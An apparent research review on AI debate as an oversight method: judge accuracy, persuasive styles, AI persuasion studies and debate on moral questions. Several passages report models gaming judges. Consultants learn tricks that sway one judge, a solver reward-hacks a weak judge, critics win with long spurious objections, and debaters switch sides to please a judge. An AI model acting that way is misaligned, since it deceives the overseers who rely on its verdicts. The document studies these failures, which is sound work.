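Judges were 9 points more accurate with a debate than with a single consultant, but 7 of those points did not depend on the debaters replying to each other. Averaging two verdicts accounts for 4 points, because it cancels the judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. Reading the cases side by side adds 3. Replies contributed at most the remaining 2 points on average, and possibly less, because the researchers had trained the debaters and consultants differently. Judges were as accurate when each debater had one turn, which allowed no replies, as when each had two.

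One of the transcripts shows why replies may have done so little. The debaters were asked why a family in a story was travelling. One said the family wanted to colonise new planets and quoted a character's plans to have many children there. The other said the family wanted money and quoted the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he had made. Both quotations were real, but in the second turn each debater accused the other of misreading the quotation they had used, and a judge who couldn't open the story had no way to tell which accusation was fair.

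Khan and colleagues had similar results with their model judges, which were most accurate after only one or two rounds. They also compared the full debate with versions that left parts out. Judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, but surprisingly did better when debaters could only quote. The arguments around the quotations must have helped the wrong side more than the right one. Most of the benefit, then, came from having two opposed readers search the story for evidence.

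These results fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic's first statement was as useful to the judge as a full exchange. The evidence on two independent consultants is less consistent. They did nearly as well as a debate here, but worse than a debate on Elasky and colleagues' programming problems and better in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. All of these judges were models, so people may benefit more from replies.

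The task may also have made replies look less useful than they are. Answers about a short story usually depend on a few passages, and a good debater quotes the best ones at the start. Replies should matter more when a case rests on a long chain of reasoning or on a statistic that leaves something out.

Having an opponent may change what debaters learn to say, even if judges gain little from reading replies. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, debate training nearly doubled how much text debaters quoted. Consultants, who argued without an opponent, seemed to quote less as training went on, though that trend was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from the first. An untrained judge agreed closely with the trained judge about which debaters were most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less closely about consultants (0.51), apparently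 because the consultants had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

### Giving one side a more persuasive style

Liu and colleagues instead studied what happens when only one side improves its presentation and the evidence stays the same. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent character whom readers had most often suspected. Each side described the case, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any.

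The researchers then rewrote the accusation and rebuttal of one side in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater kept building on facts from its own opening.
- **Verbosity:** it argued at greater length and added a supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** it used technical or legal-sounding language.
- **Fallacies:** it relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

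For each story, they applied each style to the correct side and to the incorrect side, and made two versions of each combination. Including one unaltered debate per story, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate without seeing the story, and earned a small bonus if they correctly named the culprit.

The 8.6-point shift toward the rewritten side, which has a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2, is half the difference between two groups:

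| Which side had the persuasive style | People | Share who believed the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |

Moving the style from the second speaker to the first raised the first speaker's support by 17.2 points. The 8.6 points are half of that difference, not a measured gain over an unaltered debate. The first speaker did slightly better with no rewriting than with it. That may be chance, since only 72 people read unaltered debates, but it leaves open whether the styles helped both speakers or mainly the second.

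The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that the styles worked as a group, but it doesn't show which ones did.

This was a frame shift that hardly changed average accuracy. People were right about 51% of the time in the unaltered debates and 52% in the rewritten ones. If the rewritten side was right for about half the readers, as the researchers planned, these figures imply that readers believed it about 60% of the time when it accused the culprit and 57% of the time when it accused an innocent person.

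The 51% is a more serious problem for debate than the 8.6 points. People who read the unaltered debates did no better than guessing, so the truth was no easier to defend than a falsehood. But there were only four stories, and the researchers chose the most suspicious innocent person in each. The result shows that debate can fail to help at all on hard cases, but it is weak evidence of how often debate fails.

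It also makes the styles look more powerful than they might be elsewhere, because a push of a given strength moves verdicts most when people are evenly split. In the log-odds model, a push that takes a judge from 50% to 59% sure would take one who was already 90% sure only to about 93%.

### Speaking order, and who noticed the style

People's accuracy differed more with speaking order than with the debaters' styles. In unaltered debates, people were right 75% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 32% of the time when it spoke second. Across all the debates, the figures were 63% and 41%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker.

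However, their design can't establish that. In each story the same side always spoke first, the correct side in two stories and the wrong side in the other two. Comparing the two orders therefore means comparing different stories, and some may have been harder. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where the wrong side did. The main result on style doesn't have this problem, because the researchers applied every style to both sides of every story.

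After giving a verdict, people said whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who read a rewritten debate, 55% reported bias, 30% correctly named the rewritten side, and 11% also recognised the style. Nearly half of those who read an unaltered debate reported bias that wasn't there.

People who correctly named the rewritten side believed it less often than everyone else, 48% of the time compared with 63%. But they were no better at finding the culprit, with 52% right compared with 51% of the others. Noticing the style seems to have made them distrust the debater, as a general warning about misinformation can, without helping them judge the case. It's also possible that they rejected the debater's case first. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a debater's case may be more inclined to call that debater biased.

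Confidence was also a poor sign of accuracy, since the people who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time, but the judges in that experiment had verified quotations and weeks of practice, which the people in this one lacked.

Of the people who said they had relied on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of everyone else who gave a reason. Much of that gap comes from one story about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief. There, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many people also cited physical evidence in the story about a missing quarterback, but they did slightly worse than the rest. Directing judges to physical evidence may help when the case depends on it,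 but these results don't show that it helps in general.

The 8.6 points are probably more than a typical rewriting would produce, because of how the researchers chose their debates. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. A debater who just happens to write at length should therefore gain less. But training also selects arguments that sway the judge, so the figure is a more reasonable guide to what a model might learn to do.

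### How both results can hold

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that a more persuasive style moved verdicts toward the side that used it. These findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things.

The two experiments differ mainly in who improved. In the first, both debaters had the same advantages, so any trick that worked equally well for either answer would have cancelled out. Only one debater improved in the second, and its opponent had no chance to respond to the change.

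Debaters in the story debates could also improve by finding better quotations, which gave the judge new evidence. In the detective debates, the researchers fixed the evidence and changed mainly how the debater presented it, although the verbose version also added a reason. Finding better evidence can make a judge better informed, which better presentation mostly can't do.

One result from the story debates supports this reading. When Khan and colleagues let debaters write more, the debaters' ratings with the model judge rose even though the longer arguments were not better, so the researchers gave everyone the same word limit. Their judge was therefore open to the kind of influence Liu and colleagues studied, and their debates worked partly because the word limit removed the easiest way to exert it.

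The optimistic result therefore depends on keeping the sides equal, including in style. Even when a model debates a copy of itself, the copy defending the wrong answer might find better tricks. Neither experiment shows that human judges, as opposed to model judges, become more accurate as both debaters improve.

### Whether facts do the persuading

More persuasive debaters would be less worrying if they persuaded people mainly with facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory, rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true, then discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, and the researchers varied the conversation in several ways.

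| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| AI instructed not to use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective. The AI still told people that the theory was false, and it used more stories and appeals to empathy, but these could not replace evidence. Calling the exchange a debate made no detectable difference, though the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after an ordinary conversation, by 11.8 after a single tailored message, and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Most of the effect therefore didn't need back-and-forth, similar to what Arnesen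 and colleagues found about replies.

This is good evidence that facts can persuade people who hold a strong opinion. But it is only half the evidence needed to judge debate, because the AI always argued against the theory. In a debate, a second model would defend the theory with other facts, some of them true. The experiment measured how far people follow an advocate who is usually right, and had no group with an advocate who was wrong.

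In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change British participants' views on policy questions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. It also wrote far more, averaging 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

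Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. But their limit on the AI changed the speed and length of its replies as well as the information in them, so we can't tell how much the information alone mattered. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be chance.

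If the quantity of facts does persuade, an advocate for a wrong answer who produces 20 true but marginal facts may beat an advocate for the right answer who produces the 3 that matter. The policy questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether this happened. In a debate, equal word limits remove the advantage of volume, and the opponent can point out which facts are marginal.

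### Debate as a training signal

The original reason for making debaters more persuasive was to train better models. Such training risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with its judge without doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this by training a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

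When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer were correct. In a second version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge then stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy peaked about 2 points higher and held up as training continued. The lasting accuracy matters most in practice, because when the answers aren't known, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

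But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its objections became much longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. But they acknowledge that a word limit may leave too little room to explain a complicated error.

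Kenton and colleagues describe a less successful experiment by Wells and colleagues. Debate training also made solutions more accurate there, but critics increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The results may differ because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve at the start. In both experiments, the judge was a model that stayed the same throughout. People might learn to recognize a trick they see repeatedly, or they might have weaknesses that these judges lack.

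### An experiment that varies both sides

A better test would vary the persuasiveness of each side separately. Some judges would read a debate between two ordinary advocates, some would read one in which only the correct side had extra skill, some one in which only the wrong side had it, and some one in which both did. Suppose that ordinary debates lead people to the right answer 70% of the time. These invented figures show what each theory would predict:

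| What extra skill does | Neither side has it | Only the correct side | Only the wrong side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps both sides equally | 70% | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| Helps the correct side more | 70% | 84% | 61% | 78% |
| Helps the wrong side more | 70% | 78% | 51% | 61% |

Liu and colleagues in effect compared the two middle columns of figures. Half the gap between those columns is 10 to 14 points in every row, so a result like theirs fits all three theories. Comparing the first and last columns distinguishes the theories, and Khan and colleagues did roughly that with model judges. Their result matches the second row. An experiment with people would need all four columns, because a procedure could work well when the sides are equal and still be easy to abuse when they are not.

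The experiment should also separate skill in wording from skill in finding evidence. In half the debates, advocates could improve only their wording. In the other half, they could also look for better evidence. If the explanation above is right, accuracy should stay near 70% when both sides improve only their wording, and rise when both also find better evidence.

Finally, half the judges should read cases whose advocates had seen and answered each other's arguments, and the rest two independent cases of the same length. If replies protect judges, the gap between the two middle columns should be smaller when the opponent can answer.

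These choices give 16 groups. Researchers would need about 500 verdicts in each group, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 78%, though each person could judge several debates. They would also need dozens of questions rather than four, with each side speaking first half the time on every question. They should keep the rewritten arguments that fail to sway a test judge, so the results show how much a style usually helps as well as how much it helps at its best.

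## Moral and policy questions without an agreed correct answer

All these tests need a correct answer to score against, and there is no agreed answer to whether a country should execute murderers or whether a nurse should lie to comfort a dying patient. Researchers can still count how many judges agree after a debate, but agreement is hard to interpret. If 80 out of 100 judges oppose a policy after hearing both sides, the policy's opponents may have had better reasons or a better advocate, or the judges may share a prejudice that neither advocate questioned. The vote alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

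### Endorsement after an explanation

This difficulty affects one proposed way of judging an AI system's behaviour, which is to explain to people what the system did and ask whether they endorse it. The explanation can give people facts they need. For example, a patient might object when a system withholds a drug, then approve on learning that the drug reacts badly with another medicine. But when a system explains its own behaviour, people hear only its side, and it might have persuaded them to endorse the opposite behaviour just as easily.

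*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen. The researchers asked 130 younger and older adults to judge two well-known dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. After judging whether the sacrifice was appropriate, each person read aloud an argument against their own verdict. ChatGPT had written one for each side. Afterward, 32% of people reversed their verdict in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma.

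These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people would endorse each action after hearing only the case for it. The estimate assumes that people on both sides reversed equally often and that nobody abandons a view after hearing an argument for it.

| Dilemma | Approved of the sacrifice at first | Would endorse the sacrifice after the case for it | Would endorse refusing after the case for refusing |
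|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 65% | 76% | 56% |
| Footbridge | 27% | 54% | 83% |

In both dilemmas, a majority would endorse the system's action, whichever it took, even pushing the man off the bridge. If the two sides did not reverse equally often, the individual figures would change, but the last two columns would still add up to 132% for the switch and 137% for the footbridge. The excess over 100% is the share of people who would endorse either action, depending on which explanation they heard.

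The experiment had no group that answered twice without reading an argument, so some of these people might have changed their answers anyway. People who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it, so explanations may have less influence on firmer opinions.

If an opponent presented the case against the action, people would at least hear an explanation that the system didn't control. But hearing both sides might not bring people closer to agreement, and a famous experiment suggested that it could make them disagree more.

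### Mixed evidence and opposed camps

For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one in which the death penalty seemed to deter murder and one in which it did not. Students on each side were more convinced by the study that supported their view. The researchers called this biased assimilation, meaning that people accept welcome evidence at face value and look for faults in unwelcome evidence. By the end, students on both sides said their original view had grown stronger.

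Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation when they gave people essays on two controversial issues. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, similarly found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker.

The evidence for polarisation is weaker. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reports that people with moderate opinions occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. It separately counts people who start out neutral and then take a side, because they may only be working out what they think.

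The 1979 experiment also had two weaknesses. The students estimated how much their own opinions had changed, and they all read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, avoided both problems by randomly assigning people different evidence and comparing their opinions afterwards. They ran experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. In the death penalty experiment, which used updated versions of the 1979 materials, 686 people each read two reports. Each report suggested that the death penalty reduces crime, suggested that it increases crime, or was inconclusive.

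The table shows how much higher people's answers were, on seven-point scales, after two favourable reports than after two unfavourable ones. It includes the small corrections in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which do not change the conclusions.

| Opinion | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime | 1.0 higher | 1.0 higher |
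| Support for the death penalty | 0.7 higher | 0.2 higher |

Both camps moved in the direction of the evidence, a pattern known as parallel updating. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in that direction, although only 11 were statistically significant. Opinions on gun control moved very little, perhaps because the researchers asked about it just after a mass shooting, when people had already heard many arguments.

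One group in the death penalty experiment read a report on each side, as the students had in 1979. Supporters and opponents in this group both believed in deterrence about 0.3 points more strongly than their counterparts who read two inconclusive reports, so the gap between the camps hardly changed. Yet when this group described how their opinions had changed, supporters again said they had moved toward the death penalty and opponents said they had moved away from it. People seem to be bad at judging how their own opinions have changed, so researchers who want to know whether a debate persuaded people should compare groups instead of asking participants.

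On this evidence, hearing both sides probably doesn't increase disagreement, but it may not reduce it. Two people who start four points apart and respond equally well to the same evidence can finish four points apart, so a debate could improve both people's reasoning without producing agreement.

### Deliberative polls and AI opponents

Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, add discussion to the presentation of evidence. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them briefing materials that set out the arguments on each side. Participants then spend a weekend or so talking in moderated small groups and questioning experts with competing views, and answer the survey again. At America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of more than 500 American voters, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most.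 They also came to dislike each other less. These changes were larger than those in a comparison group that did not attend.

Supporters of deliberative polls say the final survey indicates what the public would think if it were better informed. Critics ask who decides what counts as a balanced briefing. A committee drawn from both camps can remove slanted wording, but it may also leave out an argument that neither camp likes. Confident or well-educated participants may dominate the small groups. People who know that researchers are watching may give the answers they think the organisers want. Participants also get the briefing, the experts and the discussion together, so the surveys can't show which of these changed their minds. Who is in each group probably matters too, because like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk among themselves.

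AI opponents are much easier to arrange. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 American Republicans and Democrats write about contested issues such as voting by mail. Most argued with the language model GPT-5.1, either for their own view while the model opposed it, or against their own view while the model defended it. The other 58 wrote essays alone.

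People who defended their own view against the model moved about 0.4 standard deviations further toward the other side than people who defended theirs in an essay. They also moved further than people who had to argue against their own view. Their feelings about people who disagreed with them grew warmer relative to their feelings about people who agreed. Whether the model was combative or cooperative made no clear difference to people defending their own view.

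Persuasion alone would produce this convergence, so it may not show that argument brings people together. The model always opposed these people's views, so anyone it persuaded moved toward the other camp. Supporters of voting by mail heard the case against it, and opponents heard the case for it. The two camps would have converged whether the model's arguments were good or merely fluent.

The warmer feelings had faded when participants returned two weeks later, but the researchers asked about a different issue that time. The effect may therefore have lasted for the original issue. People who had argued against their own view became slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives over those two weeks. The researchers had not planned that analysis and regard the result as a hypothesis for later work.

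### Advocates with opinions of their own

Even when a model debates a copy of itself, one side may argue better on a subjective question, because the model may favour one of the answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured these preferences before holding any debates. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 on which each model answered consistently. One dilemma was whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The models then debated one another, with a less capable model as judge.

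All four models were more persuasive when they defended answers they already favoured. In a debate between two copies of one model, the copy defending the model's own view may therefore have an advantage, and on a subjective question nobody can check whether the view deserves that advantage.

This result doesn't establish that holding a view makes a model argue for it better. The four models seem to have shared many moral priorities, and the judge, whose training was probably similar, may have shared them too. If so, a debater defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view as well. Each model argued both sides of every question, which is a fair way to compare models but doesn't show whether a model did better because it held the view or because the judge did.

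Some evidence suggests that the judge had prior views on the questions. When debaters wrote simultaneously, it decided each question 24 times, with different models on each side and the arguments in different orders. On average, it gave its more frequent answer to a question in 84.5% of these trials, compared with about 58% if it had chosen at random. Carro and colleagues also suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. A better test would use questions on which the debaters disagree with each other, and human judges, whose opinions would vary more.

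The debaters also adapted to their audience. When the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge who would probably reject the model's own view, the model often switched to the side the judge would probably prefer. In the experiment, the other debater then had to take the opposing side. If both debaters could choose freely, they might both defend the side the judge preferred.

### Values, stability and agreement

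When a question has no agreed correct answer, researchers need other signs that a verdict is sound, such as whether it fits the judge's stated values. In the political experiments described earlier, people's answers matched their general outlook more closely when they had heard both frames. But people's stated values may change during a debate.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another model identified up to five values behind each debater's explanation, such as honest communication or personal autonomy. The overlap between the debaters' values rose by 30 to 60% when they initially disagreed but later reached agreement, compared with only 6 to 17% when they never agreed.

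The models may have changed their verdicts because their values changed, or they may have changed their verdicts first and then found values to match. Either way, their final verdicts would be consistent with their final values. If people also adjust their values to fit their verdicts, researchers need to ask about values before the debate. Even then, a judge with cruel values could pass the consistency test by giving a cruel verdict.

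Another sign is whether the judge still supports the verdict later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls this *reflective endorsement* and describes it with a score,

D(τ; θ_T).

Here τ is the course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at a later time *T*. The score is high if the person, looking back, would prefer a readily available alternative, and low if they still endorse what happened. It would detect a verdict that the judge found convincing during the debate but regretted the next morning.

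The result depends on the choice of *T*. A patient may regret an operation after a week and be glad of it after a year. *Constructive Alignment* mentions requiring endorsement throughout a period instead. With either version, the system may have shaped the preferences the person later uses to judge it. Someone who has talked to an assistant every day for a year may endorse its decisions partly because of those conversations. People can also stand by a verdict because they have defended it in public, or because they have not thought about it since.

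Agreement is more informative when people started on opposite sides. If supporters and opponents of a policy hear the same debate and reach the same verdict, loyalty to one camp can't easily explain it. Such agreement would also be better evidence than the convergence in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where the two camps heard different cases. But rival camps can share a prejudice. In the nineteenth century, many men who disagreed about trade or religion agreed that women should not vote. Continued disagreement also doesn't show that a debate has failed, because people can respond to the same evidence in the same way and remain far apart.

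### Changing the advocate and the order

Experimenters can also test invariance without an answer key, by changing which side gets the better advocate and which speaks first. Suppose they want people to judge a proposed curfew. They rank debaters by their record on other questions, then divide 400 people into four groups of 100. Each group hears one debate, and these are the numbers who approve of the curfew afterwards:

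| | Pro side speaks first | Con side speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Pro side has the stronger debater | 62 | 58 |
| Con side has the stronger debater | 41 | 37 |

Approval averages 60 when the pro side has the stronger debater and 39 when the con side does, a difference of 21 points. It averages 51.5 when the pro side speaks first and 47.5 when the con side does, a difference of 4 points. The side with the stronger debater wins the majority regardless of who speaks first.

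With groups this small, the debater's effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 31 points. The effect of order could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to 14 points, so order may have no effect. The experimenters would need roughly 2,450 people for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect.

Experimenters should also try more than one format. In the Reddit debates, when both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of disputes with one opponent and 0.6% with the other. But when the models took turns, it tended to follow verdicts the others had already given. An experimenter who had tried only simultaneous answers would have concluded that its verdicts were hard to influence.

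Some of the 21-point gap may be justified, because a stronger debater may have thought of something important that the weaker one missed, such as the effect of a curfew on people who work at night. The experimenters could test this by giving the weaker debater a list of the stronger one's arguments to make in their own words. If the gap closes, the content of the arguments caused it, and if it remains, the delivery did.

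Even if all four groups had given the same result, with 70 people approving, the verdict could still be wrong. Everyone may have decided before the debate and ignored it, as the judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment may often have done. Or both advocates may have left out the same consideration. If a town debates whether to dump waste in a river, and only its own residents vote, neither side may see any advantage in mentioning the people downstream. The omission would affect every group equally, so changing the advocates or the order would not reveal it.

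### Whether success on factual questions carries over

Debate has made people more accurate on some factual questions, which is arguably a reason to give it some trust on moral questions too. People often rely on instruments in conditions where they haven't tested them. For example, someone who has checked a thermometer in ice water and in boiling water will trust it on a warm day.

The best case for this view is that moral and factual debates have much in common. Moral disputes depend on factual claims, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. An opponent can also point out ambiguous words, invalid inferences and principles that people apply only when it suits them. A judge who has learned to ignore jargon in a factual debate might also ignore it in a debate about euthanasia. Rejecting debate because disputed moral questions have no agreed correct answers would also mean rejecting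 every alternative, including an AI system's own explanation.

The strongest argument against applying results from factual debates to moral ones is that the correct side in a factual debate had help that may not be available in a moral debate. In several experiments, debaters could support a true answer with verified quotations from a text, but no quotation can show that liberty matters more than safety. Researchers can also use an answer key to detect a bias that most judges share, but on a moral question the same bias would look like consensus. And if moral questions have no correct answers, debate cannot make judgments about them more accurate, although it could still make people better informed and more consistent. A moral debate may therefore require a different ability from the one the factual tests measured.

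The death penalty experiment by Guess and Coppock suggests that better facts might leave much of a moral disagreement unresolved. The reports moved opponents' belief in deterrence by one point but their support for the death penalty by only about 0.2. Presumably most of them had other reasons for opposing it, such as the risk of executing an innocent person or the belief that the state should not kill, so a debate that settled the deterrence question would have changed few of their minds about the death penalty.

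Success on factual questions is therefore a good reason to use debate for the factual parts of a moral dispute, but a weaker reason to trust it on the choice between values. Researchers could partly test whether debate works for value choices by using moral questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. For example, one dilemma in Carro and colleagues' set asks whether a judge should take a large bribe to rule in a defendant's favour. Researchers could assign the stronger debater to defend taking the bribe. Debate would fail this easy test if many people then approved of taking it. Passing the test is necessary, but would reveal little about cases where thoughtful people disagree. In those cases, the people judging the debate could report which facts they accepted separately from which value decided their verdict, so that someone who accepts the same facts can see where the disagreement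 lies.
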